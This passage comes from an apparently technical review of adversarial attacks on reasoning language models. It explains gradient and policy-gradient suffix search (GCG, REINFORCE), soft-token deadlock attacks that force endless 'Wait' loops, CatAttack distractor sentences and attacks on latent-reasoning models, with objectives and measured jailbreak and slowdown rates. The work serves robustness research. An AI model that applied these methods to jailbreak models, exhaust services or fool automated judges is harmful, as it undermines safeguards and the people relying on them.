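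Miao and colleagues were comparing the attack with their own, so they had less reason to tune it. The two groups' conditions also differed enough that, without any attack, the same Qwen model solved 99.4 per cent of GSM8K problems in one study and about 85 per cent in the other. Si and colleagues used another language model to extract the final number from each answer, and some of their accuracy changes may be due to extraction errors.

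Miao and colleagues use a short target instead of a long one. Their Chatter Attack places 20 optimised tokens before the question to make the reasoning chain open with a phrase such as "Okay, so I need to add a twist". They looked for phrases with low perplexity, meaning that a model assigns them high probability, because improbable openings are harder to elicit. With only this opening as the target, the distilled Qwen model's output on GSM8K averaged 8,088 tokens.

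Two further losses raised the average output to 13,346 tokens. One makes the model attend to the opening phrase whenever it writes a word like "wait", and the other makes its next-token predictions less certain. Accuracy fell to 70.4 per cent, mainly because many outputs reached the 16,384-token limit before the model had answered. The attack had a smaller effect on QwQ-32B, whose output grew to 3,298 tokens.

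The short target works because many continuations serve the attacker equally well. Unlike a wrong verdict from the code reviewer, a long reasoning chain seems to need only an opening that disrupts the model's usual behaviour, and the attacker doesn't have to specify the thousands of tokens that follow.

All these optimised strings look like gibberish, so they fail the non-suspicion criterion. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) argues that a filter that rejects high-perplexity text can catch them. Its tests covered a similar gradient attack, not the one by Si and colleagues, and an input check flagged every example. Limiting the length of replies also helps. When Miao and colleagues capped replies at 8,192 tokens in a simulated service, the average number of requests in progress during an attack fell from 17.4 to 6.2, compared with 2.2 without an attack.

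*ReasoningBomb* also shows that the length of a reasoning chain is partly predictable before the chain begins. It trains a small network to predict the length from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. For pairs of new prompts, the network correctly identified the one with the longer chain 71 per cent of the time. Each prediction took a fraction of a millisecond, whereas measuring the real length took between 23 and 191 seconds per prompt, with the most successful prompts taking the longest. The paper uses the predictions as a reward for training a model that writes puzzles, but an attacker could also differentiate them with respect to the prompt, as with an early prediction of the code reviewer's verdict.

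### One embedding that keeps a model from finishing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, placed a single soft token before the question and optimised it to make the model write "Wait" or "But" at the end of each sentence. This attack allows more freedom in the input, because a soft token's embedding need not match any token in the vocabulary, and its target output is less demanding.

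They needed recorded reasoning for this but no particular target. Let $e$ be the soft token, $x$ a question and $a$ a recorded solution. $P$ is the set of positions in $a$ with a punctuation mark that ends a step, and $T$ is the set of wanted words. The attack maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(e) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid e, x, a_1, \dots, a_j)$$

This resembles the excessive reasoning loss, but it applies only at the ends of sentences, where the wanted words fit naturally, and it adds up probabilities instead of their logarithms. With logarithms, raising a word's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as raising it from 10 to 100 per cent, although only the second increase would noticeably change what the model writes.

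The training set had 20 hard competition problems, with solutions from the distilled Qwen model even when the attack's target was the distilled Llama model. At each of 1,000 steps, the program picked one problem and its solution and adjusted the soft token by gradient descent. Each step took one forward and one backward pass, so training needed far fewer passes than GCG needs for one suffix.

Zhang and colleagues tested the soft token on the first 50 problems of GSM8K with the distilled Llama model. Without it, the model wrote 921 tokens on average and reached the 4,000-token limit on one problem. With the soft token in front of the question, it reached the limit on all 50.

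A single vector worked on all the problems, although the attacker had not optimised it for them. A vector trained on only one problem also reached a low loss but generalised poorly. Twenty training problems were enough for the vector to generalise, probably because the objective has little to do with the content of any question.

The objective is also unusually robust when the model's output no longer matches the recorded chain. Even if the model departs from the recorded solution immediately, its new text will soon contain another full stop or question mark, and the soft token makes "Wait" likely there too.

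Published examples of this attack's output consist largely of phrases like "Wait, but wait" and make no progress on the problem. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) later attributed 56.2 per cent of the errors in such chains to reasoning loops and 31.2 per cent to misreading the problem. With Si and colleagues' suffixes, by contrast, the models could still finish and usually answered correctly.

### Why the nearest real token did not work

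Projection turns a soft token into text a user can type by replacing its vector with the embedding of the nearest real token. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the loss returned to roughly its level before training. The projection gap is the effect lost in this replacement.

Researchers had met the problem before when optimising soft tokens to make language models better at a task. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) formally defines the projection, and *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) cites evidence that mapping a good soft prompt to its nearest tokens greatly reduces performance.

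Nothing in the objective keeps the vector near real tokens. Zhang and colleagues give the standard deviation of the model's embedding values as about 0.02, and their optimiser can change each number in the vector by roughly 0.001 per step. In 1,000 steps it can therefore move each number by up to about 1, which is 50 times the standard deviation. GBDA's mixtures are more constrained, because a weighted average of embeddings can't lie outside the region that the embeddings span.

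To see how exactly the vector has to be right, Zhang and colleagues trained two vectors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, from different random starts. They then tested points on the straight line between them:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_1 + \alpha\,e_2$$

Near either end of the line, the loss on ten test examples stayed low, so the attack still works after small changes to the vector. When the researchers projected each point to its nearest token, the loss was high along the entire line, even at its ends. They conclude that projection moves the vector too far for the attack to keep working. The projection test may be less informative than it looks, because many points on the line could share the same nearest token, leaving only a few tokens tested.

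Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the vector at each training step to make it tolerate more change. The attack still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the spread of real embeddings, but projection destroyed the effect as before.

Distance therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the vector still worked after random shifts much longer than a typical embedding. The direction of the shift probably matters more. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient, as in Miyato and colleagues' work on classifiers, but projection moves the vector back towards the real tokens, undoing the movement that made it effective.

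Other fixes also failed. Zhang and colleagues projected the vector every 300 steps and continued training, hoping it would settle near a real token. The loss jumped at each projection, fell again during training and jumped about as high at the next one. They also tried measuring distance in other ways, reducing the number of dimensions before projecting and using ten vectors instead of one, but none of these solved the problem. They then altered the model itself, which is a different kind of attack.

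Their method projects the vector onto real tokens only every 300 steps, so the vector can drift away from them in between. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) describes PEZ, which projects at every step. It computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, applies it to the soft tokens and repeats. PEZ therefore always computes the gradient on text that someone could type, but that text changes only when a soft token moves far enough to have a different nearest real token.

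### How much a search over real tokens recovers

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) measured the projection gap on the harmless task of making a model answer English questions in German. Akar first computed the average difference between the model's internal states on German and English texts. Adding this difference to the model's internal states makes it more likely to use German. Akar then searched for a suffix that would produce the same internal states from the input alone.

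Akar compared 20 soft tokens with 20 real tokens found by a version of GCG, using 30 questions and the same target states. The table shows the percentage of answers in German:

| Suffix | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Real tokens found by search | 53.3 | 80.0 |

Replacing the soft tokens with their nearest real tokens cut the rate of German answers from above 90 per cent to zero. The search over real tokens recovered more than half of the soft tokens' success on Gemma and most of it on Qwen. When Akar doubled the strength of the target, the search reached 86.7 per cent on Gemma and 96.7 per cent on Qwen. On Qwen it overtook the soft tokens, whose success had fallen to 70 per cent because the model often returned nothing. The samples are small and most of the experiments used a single random start, but the drop to zero after replacing the soft tokens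 is too large to be chance.

A failed projection therefore doesn't show that no text would work. A plain request to answer in German would presumably have succeeded, but the nearest-token method didn't find it or anything equivalent. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' single vector. All the repairs they describe start from a soft token, so they don't show what GCG would find by searching for real tokens with the same objective. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that text can come close to the same effect, at least on the distilled Qwen model. With greedy decoding, their 20 real tokens produced outputs averaging nearly 15,000 tokens, near the limit of 16,384.

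## Scoring sampled answers instead of a fixed target

An attack on a recorded chain fixes in advance the text the model should write. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) instead let the model write several whole responses and score each one. They then change the prompt to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. A response includes any chain of thought, so this objective covers an edit's effect on both the chain and the answer that follows.

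### The policy gradient

Take again the news item about a central bank, which the model correctly labels Business, and an attacker who adds a suffix to get World. Let $y$ be a whole response, with a reward $R(y)$ of 1 if it ends in World and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants to maximise the expected reward:

$$V(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

With these rewards, $V$ is the probability that the model answers World, the same quantity as the earlier sum over chains. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) argues that rewards of 0 and 1 likewise lead the plain algorithm to maximise the probability of a correct answer in training.

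The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$, so

$$\nabla_x V = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_x p(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_x \ln p(y \mid x)$$

The last expression is an average over the responses the model writes, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. The program feeds each sampled response back to the model as fixed text and differentiates its log-probability with respect to the prompt, as it would with a target string, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling. This estimate is a policy gradient, as used in the classic REINFORCE algorithm. Developers use policy gradients to change a model's weights, but this attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt.

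The estimate is less noisy if the attacker compares each reward with the others. For $K$ samples, Geisler and colleagues give response $y_i$ the weight

$$w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)$$

and the attack raises $\sum_i w_i \ln p(y_i \mid x)$. Subtracting the average of the other rewards doesn't bias the estimate. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so a constant multiplied by $\nabla_x \ln p(y \mid x)$ averages out to zero.

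Suppose the model writes three responses to the central bank item:

| Sampled response | Reward | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions talks between governments, answers World | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| mentions interest rates, answers Business | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| mentions bank lending, answers Business | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The attack now looks for a suffix that makes the World response more likely and both Business responses less likely. If all three had answered Business, every weight would be zero and the attacker would learn nothing. Geisler and colleagues therefore adjust the average slightly, so that the attack makes all the samples less likely when they all fail and more likely when they all succeed.

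In the code reviewer example, the attack with this objective finds the function name that a gradient along a recorded chain missed. That name raised the probability of the faulty chain from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered the sound chain's from 0.9 to 0.7, without changing the verdict that follows either chain. Suppose ten samples with the old name include nine sound chains that end in "not vulnerable" and one faulty chain that ends in "vulnerable". The faulty chain gets a weight of 1 and each sound chain gets −0.11. The new name then raises the objective by $\ln 3 + \ln(0.9/0.7) = 1.35$. The rival name, which only raised the error after the sound chain from 2 to 5 per cent, raises the objective by 0.03. The ranking now agrees with the true effects, which were 18.6 and 2.7 points.

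Optimizing for a fixed target string is a special case of the same objective. The attacker uses the target as the only sample, gives it a reward of 1 and subtracts no baseline, which leaves $\ln p(\text{target} \mid x)$. Its gradient is a biased estimate of the policy gradient, because the model might never write the target and might reach the attacker's goal in many other ways.

### Using the estimate in GCG

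The policy gradient fits into GCG, which shortlists token swaps by gradient and measures the loss of each candidate. One step goes as follows:

1. Generate responses to the current text, and compute their rewards and weights.
2. Differentiate the weighted sum of log-probabilities with respect to the prompt, and shortlist swaps.
3. Build 512 candidate texts with one swap each.
4. Compute the weighted sum for every candidate, using the responses from step 1, and keep the candidate with the highest value.

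Step 4 requires no new sampling, because one forward pass gives the log-probability of an existing response under a new prompt. Suppose the swap to "embassy" raises the log-probabilities of the three responses above by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Because all three become more likely, the weighted sum is only 0.8 − 0.35 − 0.45 = 0. The swap to "border" changes them by +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1, which gives 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.65. An attacker using the World response as a fixed target would pick "embassy", even though "border" has the higher weighted sum.

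Geisler and colleagues use at most four responses per step, so they choose them deliberately. One is random, and another is the text the model writes when it always takes the most probable token. They add a fixed target string as a seed and, once the attack has succeeded, the most probable successful response so far. The formula assumes that responses are sampled according to the model's own probabilities. Choosing them departs from that assumption, but it gives the attack a response to optimize towards when successes are rare.

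They tested whether the attack could make chat models comply with requests the models had been trained to refuse, using another language model as the judge. On Llama 3 8B, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35 to 73 per cent, and it also helped on the four other models. A fixed target could fail even when the attack came close to optimising it. In one case, the model had a better than 60 per cent chance of beginning its answer with the target, but then continued in a way that didn't help the attacker.

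Adding only a random response to the fixed target didn't help, but including a successful response raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B to 56 per cent, and adding the most probable response brought it to 73 per cent.

Surprisingly, the policy gradient may not have contributed much. A shortlist from the fixed target's gradient worked well enough, as long as the new objective was used to choose among the candidates. With the new objective, even random swaps did much better than ordinary GCG, although gradient-based shortlists did better still. This fits the earlier evidence that GCG gets much of its strength from measuring candidates instead of relying on the gradient's ranking.

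### What a long chain of thought adds

None of these models reasoned at length. The researchers cut responses off at 128 tokens during optimisation and checked the final prompts with up to 512. They also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens, which showed early whether a response was heading towards success. A reasoning model may not have named any label after 128 tokens, in which case a tester couldn't score its answer yet.

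A harder target also makes rewards rarer. If the model answers World on one run in a hundred, three random samples include a success only 3 per cent of the time, and the attacker needs about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where policy gradients vanish and learning stalls when correct chains are rare. Its method starts the model partway through a chain that succeeded earlier and lets it write the rest. The trained models also improved on problems they had to solve from the beginning.

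An attacker could borrow the idea by starting from a recorded chain that ended in World. But the model would eventually have to write that opening itself, and a short suffix probably can't change its behaviour as much as new weights can. Good seeds did help Geisler and colleagues. Against a version of Llama 3 with an added defence, the fixed target succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the new objective 23 per cent. When they used successful responses from the undefended model as seeds, the rate was 50 per cent, though only on the prompts for which they had such responses.

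Longer responses also make the estimate noisier. Suppose a swap raises the log-probability of the sentence that settles the topic by 0.5, and shifts the log-probability of every token by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 100 tokens, the random shifts add up to about 0.2, so the useful change stands out. Over 10,000 tokens, they add up to about 2 and hide it. The attacker would need to average over 100 times as many responses to bring the noise back to its 100-token level. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) identifies a similar trade-off in training, where learning from fixed examples introduces bias and learning from sampled chains produces high-variance gradients.

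The noise is hard to filter out because the attacker doesn't know which tokens led to the answer. Every token in a response gets the same weight. If a chain has two pages of reasoning about Business before it ends in World, the attack tries to make those two pages more likely too. Developers have the same problem. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that training on correct answers rarely rewards the chain itself, which may encourage poor reasoning strategies. An attacker could estimate each sentence's contribution by cutting the chain at that sentence and sampling new endings, as Macar and colleagues did with hints. At 100 endings per sentence, a chain of 100 sentences would take 10,000 partial runs.

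Computation also grows with response length. Scoring 512 candidates on three 128-token responses means processing about 200,000 response tokens per step. With 3,000-token responses, this rises to 4.6 million per step, or 2.3 billion over 500 steps. Sampling new chains for every candidate would still take much more computation. With 1,000-token chains, the code reviewer's attacker had to generate 51 million tokens per step, while scoring three existing chains requires processing only 1.5 million, and the model can process existing text in parallel. Scoring takes less computation because it measures every candidate on the same three chains, but those scores may be a poor guide to what the model would write after the swap.

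### When optimisation exploits the scorer

A program can score a topic label by checking whether it matches the target, "World", but the attacker also needs the label to be wrong. A suffix about an embassy siege could get the full reward by turning the item into world news, which would make "World" the correct label. The reward therefore needs a second check that the correct label hasn't changed. For open-ended answers, even the main score usually has to come from another language model.

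Such judges make mistakes that an optimiser can find. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) asked language models to compare responses with a reference answer and found that many, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, accepted meaningless phrases as correct. A model can discover such phrases by itself during training. According to the review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model ended up writing little more than the opening words of a solution because the judge rewarded them.

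*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how far automated judges' errors distort attack results. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had counted as successful attacks, and agreed with it on 1,437, or 22 per cent. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

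These figures overstate how inaccurate the judges are in general. Every response had already been scored as a success by one judge, so the collection leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But such responses determine a reported success rate, and an attack that searches for high scores will keep producing them.

In that study, JailJudge, one of the judges, ranked a real success from Llama 3.1 8B above a false one 64 per cent of the time for ordinary GCG and 48 per cent for the policy-gradient version. That is what one would expect if optimising against a judge produced misleading responses. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently as the attacks progressed, as they should have if the attacks were steadily getting better at fooling the judges. The human ratings didn't rise consistently either, so the firmer conclusion is that more optimisation didn't reliably bring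 more real success.

Repeated sampling can exploit a judge's errors without using gradients. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly accepts one failure in a thousand, 10,000 failures produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that people also accepted. For example, a reported rate of 80 per cent with a precision of 25 per cent would become 20 per cent. The researchers recommend collecting several accepted responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

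### CatAttack: searching on a cheaper model

A tester can avoid generating long reasoning chains during the search by using a model that doesn't write them. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* with CatAttack, which adds irrelevant sentences to maths problems. Their target was the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but they searched on DeepSeek V3, a weaker and cheaper model from the same family.

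GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after a problem, without changing the problem. It also checked its own proposals for changes of meaning. V3 answered the altered problem, and a judge model compared the answer with the known solution. If V3 was right, GPT-4o was given the failed attack and tried again, up to 20 times. The search uses only V3's answers, so it needs no gradient from either DeepSeek model.

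V3 correctly solved 1,618 of the 2,000 original problems, and the search found altered versions of 574 of these, or 35 per cent, that V3 got wrong. R1 also got 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong, a transfer rate of about 20 per cent. The researchers checked these 114 by hand and found that only about 60 per cent had kept their original meaning. R1 was actually wrong on about 80 per cent of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine errors from the original 1,618 problems.

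From these cases the researchers took three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save 20 per cent of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each to 225 new problems and ran every version six times. The table shows the error rate as a multiple of the model's normal error rate:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
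|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cat fact | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

In absolute terms, the last row means a rise from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent for R1 and from about 2.8 to 8.0 per cent for the distilled model. These are the paper's headline figures, but they count an attack on a problem as successful if any of the three sentences led to an error. Even if the sentences had no effect, three independent tries at R1's normal error rate of 1.5 per cent would produce at least one error 4.4 per cent of the time. For the distilled model the figure would be 8.2 per cent, slightly more than the measured rate.

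Errors probably cluster on hard problems, so actual repeated tries would produce fewer errors than this, and some of the increase may be real. The rows for single sentences are a fairer test, and they suggest that the savings advice and the suggested answer had some effect on R1 but that the cat fact, which gave the attack its name, had none. Yet the abstract says the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error.

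In a published example, R1 correctly calculated the side of a triangle as 61 in a response of 2,346 tokens. With the question about 175 added, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. The added question resembles the professor's hint more than a distraction because it contains a specific wrong answer.

Rajeev and colleagues also report that, with the added sentences, 16.2 per cent of R1's responses and 9.9 per cent of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than twice as long as the original response. Some would be that long even without the added sentences, because a reasoning model's response length varies a lot between runs.

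Irrelevant text can lower accuracy more when it relates to the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting information to maths problems and found that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points of accuracy, while writing about 3,100 tokens per problem. The most harmful distractions gave quantities for other people or things related to the one in the question. Models confused these quantities with the ones they needed, a mistake that an unrelated fact about cats is less likely to cause.

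CatAttack's sentences are ordinary English, so they would pass a filter that rejects gibberish. Its main drawback is that the search doesn't use the victim's chain of thought. It finds weaknesses that V3 happens to share with R1, and it can't refine a sentence that almost works on R1 or look for weaknesses that only reasoning models have.

### RL-ATTACK: training a model to rewrite text

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, used a policy gradient to train a model that makes the edits. Their rewriter is a version of BERT that proposes replacements for selected tokens, and they trained only 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. For an original text $x$ with correct label $y$, the reward for a rewritten text $x'$ is the drop in the victim's confidence:

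$$r = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')$$

Training raises $r \ln A_\theta(x' \mid x)$, where $A_\theta(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the rewriter makes those replacements. If three replacements lower the victim's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward $r$ is 0.4, and training makes the same replacements more likely in similar texts. The gradient passes only through the rewriter, so the victim can be a closed service as long as it returns probabilities.

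This arrangement would also avoid one source of noise in attacks on reasoning models. Geisler and colleagues' method sums the log-probabilities of every token the victim writes, and there can be thousands. The rewriter's objective includes only those of its own few replacements, however long the victim's reasoning is. The reward would still vary from run to run.

To attack a text, the program first removes each token in turn to see which ones affect the victim's confidence most. It then tries up to 40 of the rewriter's suggestions at each of the top three positions and stops when the label changes. Chen and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attack, with the average number of queries per text in brackets:

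| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% (13) | 0.9% (15) | 0.8% (16) |
| Same rewriter, untrained | 5.7% (18) | 3.0% (14) | 2.1% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.0% (60) | 9.6% (78) | 8.3% (86) |

Training the rewriter helped, but the untrained rewriter already produced most of the effect. Attacks with access only to the victim model's labels reached 1.3 per cent on SNLI, using 1,000 queries per text.

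The edits are easy to notice. In one successful attack, replacing the full stop after "people" with a "g" changed the classifier's answer from entailment to neutral. The method has no grammar check. Chen and colleagues designed a reward for preserving meaning but gave it a weight of zero in the final version, relying on the limit of three edits instead.

To avoid querying the victim chat model during training, they used a safety classifier, Llama Guard, as a stand-in. They tested the rewriter on three chat models, cutting replies off at 96 tokens. The trained rewriter did better than the untrained one in all six combinations of model and judge, but in five of them the difference was less than twice the standard error. None of the 99 training configurations they tried was clearly best.

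The choice of judge changed the results more than training did. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama Guard rated 11.5 per cent of the replies safe after the attack, while OpenAI's moderation service rated 42.0 per cent safe. The gap was even wider with the untrained rewriter, at 15.5 against 61.5 per cent, so it probably reflects different standards for what counts as safe rather than the trained rewriter exploiting Llama Guard, the judge it was trained against.

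Chen and colleagues' experiments don't cover long reasoning. The main difficulty there would be the reward, because a single run gives only a 0 or a 1. This is workable in training, where the errors average out over many texts. The rewriter for chat models trained on about 16,800 rewritten prompts. Running one chain for each would take about a third of the 51,200 chains in a single GCG step with 100 runs per candidate. The 0-or-1 reward is a bigger problem for the search on each new text, which has to detect small drops in confidence. At 100 runs per query, an attack that needs 15 queries on a classifier would need 1,500 chains on a reasoning model.

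## Models that reason in continuous vectors: what happens when the gradient passes through

When a reasoning model writes out its steps, sampling the tokens blocks the gradient. Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, carry out their intermediate steps as continuous vectors and sample no tokens until they reach the answer, so backpropagation can run from the answer through every step to the prompt. If the blocked gradient is what protects models that write out their reasoning, the same attack should work much better on latent models.

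### Feeding a hidden state back as input

Before a language model picks its next token, it summarises the text so far in a hidden state, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Normally the program uses that vector to pick a token, whose embedding becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, a method that skips picking a token and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input embedding. After a fixed number of these latent steps, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

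Coconut models first learn from written solutions. Training then replaces the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. A Coconut model based on GPT-2 solved 34.1 per cent of GSM8K problems using six latent steps. GPT-2 solved 42.9 per cent when trained to write reasoning chains of about 25 tokens, and 16.5 per cent when trained to answer directly.

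*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the latent steps in a single stage. One network solves each problem twice, once with a written chain of reasoning and once with six latent steps. Training pulls the network's internal state just before the latent version's answer towards its state at the same point in the written version. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small extra network, called the projection, before feeding it back.

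Let $x$ be the prompt's embeddings, $h_k$ the hidden state at latent step $k$, and $g$ the function that turns a hidden state into the next input. In Coconut $g$ changes nothing, and in CODI it is the projection. Each state depends on the prompt and on all earlier states:

$$h_k = F\big(x, g(h_1), \dots, g(h_{k-1})\big)$$

If the loss on the answer is $\mathcal{L}(x, h_1, \dots, h_K)$, the chain rule gives

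$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{dh_k}{dx}, \qquad \frac{dh_k}{dx} = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x} + \sum_{j<k} \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dx}$$

The term $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x$ is the effect of the prompt with the latent steps held fixed, like the answer term for the code reviewer. The sum over $k$ corresponds to the chain term, which drops out when an attacker holds a written chain fixed.

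Suppose a model takes two latent steps and every quantity is a single number. For each unit of change in the input, the loss rises by 0.1 directly and the first state rises by 0.5. The second state rises by 0.2 directly and by 0.8 for each unit of change in the first, for a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the loss also rises by 0.3 per unit of the first state and 1.0 per unit of the second, the full derivative is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.85. An attacker who held the latent states fixed would compute a derivative of only 0.1.

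Each prompt also leads to only one sequence of hidden states, so a single run gives the answer's probability without a sum over possible chains. Testing a new prompt recomputes the latent steps, so they always match the prompt, unlike a chain recorded from an earlier one. The prompt still consists of tokens, so the attacker needs GCG or a similar search to turn the gradient into text.

A gradient can pass through the continuous vectors and still be weak. Shen and colleagues note that the signal has to travel back through at least six steps to reach the first latent step, which may hinder training. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) attributes one gradient-based method's failure on a latent model to the projection layer, which compresses the signal from individual tokens.

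### Three and five tokens in front of a sum

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, used GCG against five latent models and two models that write out their chains. They placed three or five tokens before an arithmetic problem and searched for the tokens that would maximise

$$p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of one chosen wrong answer. Each search ran for up to 30 rounds with 40 candidates per round, and it stopped early if the model answered incorrectly. The problems were 300 from GSM8K and 100 each from SVAMP and MultiArith, two sets of simpler word problems.

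The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved:

| Model | Chain | Parameters | No prefix | Three tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | written | 1 billion | 40.67 | 30.22 | 25.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | written | 1.5 billion | 77.33 | 60.67 | 61.44 |
| CODI | latent | 1 billion | 56.00 | 7.78 | 3.89 |
| SIM-CoT | latent | 124 million | 42.67 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
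| PCCoT | latent | 124 million | 48.33 | 2.67 | 1.11 |
| CoLaR | latent | 1.5 billion | 27.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| RoT | latent | 2 billion | 24.33 | 8.00 | 4.22 |

The contrast was even sharper on MultiArith. CODI and the DeepSeek model both solved 98 per cent of those problems without a prefix. With a five-token prefix, the DeepSeek model still solved 95 per cent, but CODI solved only 7 per cent. Another language model judged that about 2 per cent or fewer of the three-token prefixes could change a problem's correct answer.

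Chen and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning was generally less robust than written reasoning in their tests. They suggest that a long written chain lets a model reconsider an early mistake, while a few latent steps may not.

### Sturdier models or a weaker attack

That conclusion requires the attack to be about equally strong against both kinds of model. Chen and colleagues publish the procedure for the latent models. The program runs the latent steps, compares the scores of the wrong and correct answers at the answer's position, and backpropagates to the prefix. They don't explain how they computed $p_{\text{wrong}}$ and $p_{\text{correct}}$ for the two models that write chains.

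The obvious ways to measure the probabilities would all handicap the attacker. Measuring them directly after the problem would target the answer the model gives without reasoning first. Measuring them after a recorded chain would omit the chain term. Sampling a new chain for each candidate would be sounder, but it could take 1,200 chains per problem, and Chen and colleagues don't describe doing this.

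Their other results offer a check. In a black-box test, they placed each of 30 irrelevant facts before the problems, such as "A week has 7 days." No gradient was involved in choosing these sentences. The table gives the share of its original GSM8K accuracy that each model kept, first averaged over the 30 facts and then with the optimised five-token prefixes:

| Model | Average fact | Optimised prefix |
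|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (written) | 73% | 62% |
| DeepSeek (written) | 86% | 79% |
| CODI | 64% | 7% |
| SIM-CoT | 40% | 2% |
| PCCoT | 44% | 2% |
| CoLaR | 32% | 1% |
| RoT | 47% | 17% |

An optimised prefix should do far more damage than a typical sentence about the calendar. It did against the latent models, but against the written-chain models it did only slightly more. On MultiArith, the DeepSeek model kept 97 per cent of its accuracy in both tests. The comparison is inexact, because the calendar facts are longer than the five-token prefixes and only the prefix test is restricted to problems the model had originally solved. Still, gradient masking would be expected to produce this pattern. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K accuracy was also no lower with five tokens than with three, although two extra tokens should have given a working search more freedom.

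The weaker attack can't explain the whole gap. The facts involved no gradient, yet every latent model still kept less of its accuracy than either written-chain model on all three datasets. The remaining gap varies by pair. CODI trailed the Llama model it started from by 9 points with the facts and 55 with the optimised prefixes, so most of its apparent disadvantage seems to come from the attack. CoLaR trailed the DeepSeek model it started from by about 54 points with the facts and 79 with the prefixes, so much of its weakness appears real.

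Model size doesn't explain that weakness. SIM-CoT and PCCoT are about a tenth as large as Llama 3.2, but CoLaR is as large as the DeepSeek model, and RoT is larger than both written-chain models. Howe and colleagues found that extra size made classifiers more robust on only some tasks.

Differences in training are a more serious confound. Shen and colleagues trained CODI on 385,000 maths problems whose solutions consisted only of equations. A model trained on such narrow data may learn to treat any number it sees as part of the calculation. Llama 3.2 is a general chat model and must have seen plenty of irrelevant remarks. Numbers did have a large effect on CODI. On GSM8K, 70 per cent of the five-token prefixes optimised against it contained a number, compared with less than 1 per cent of those optimised against Llama. When Chen and colleagues barred numbers from the search, CODI's accuracy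 under attack rose from 7.78 to 26 per cent. CoLaR's training had evidently weakened it considerably even before the attack, since it solved 27.33 per cent of the problems and the model it started from solved 77.33 per cent.

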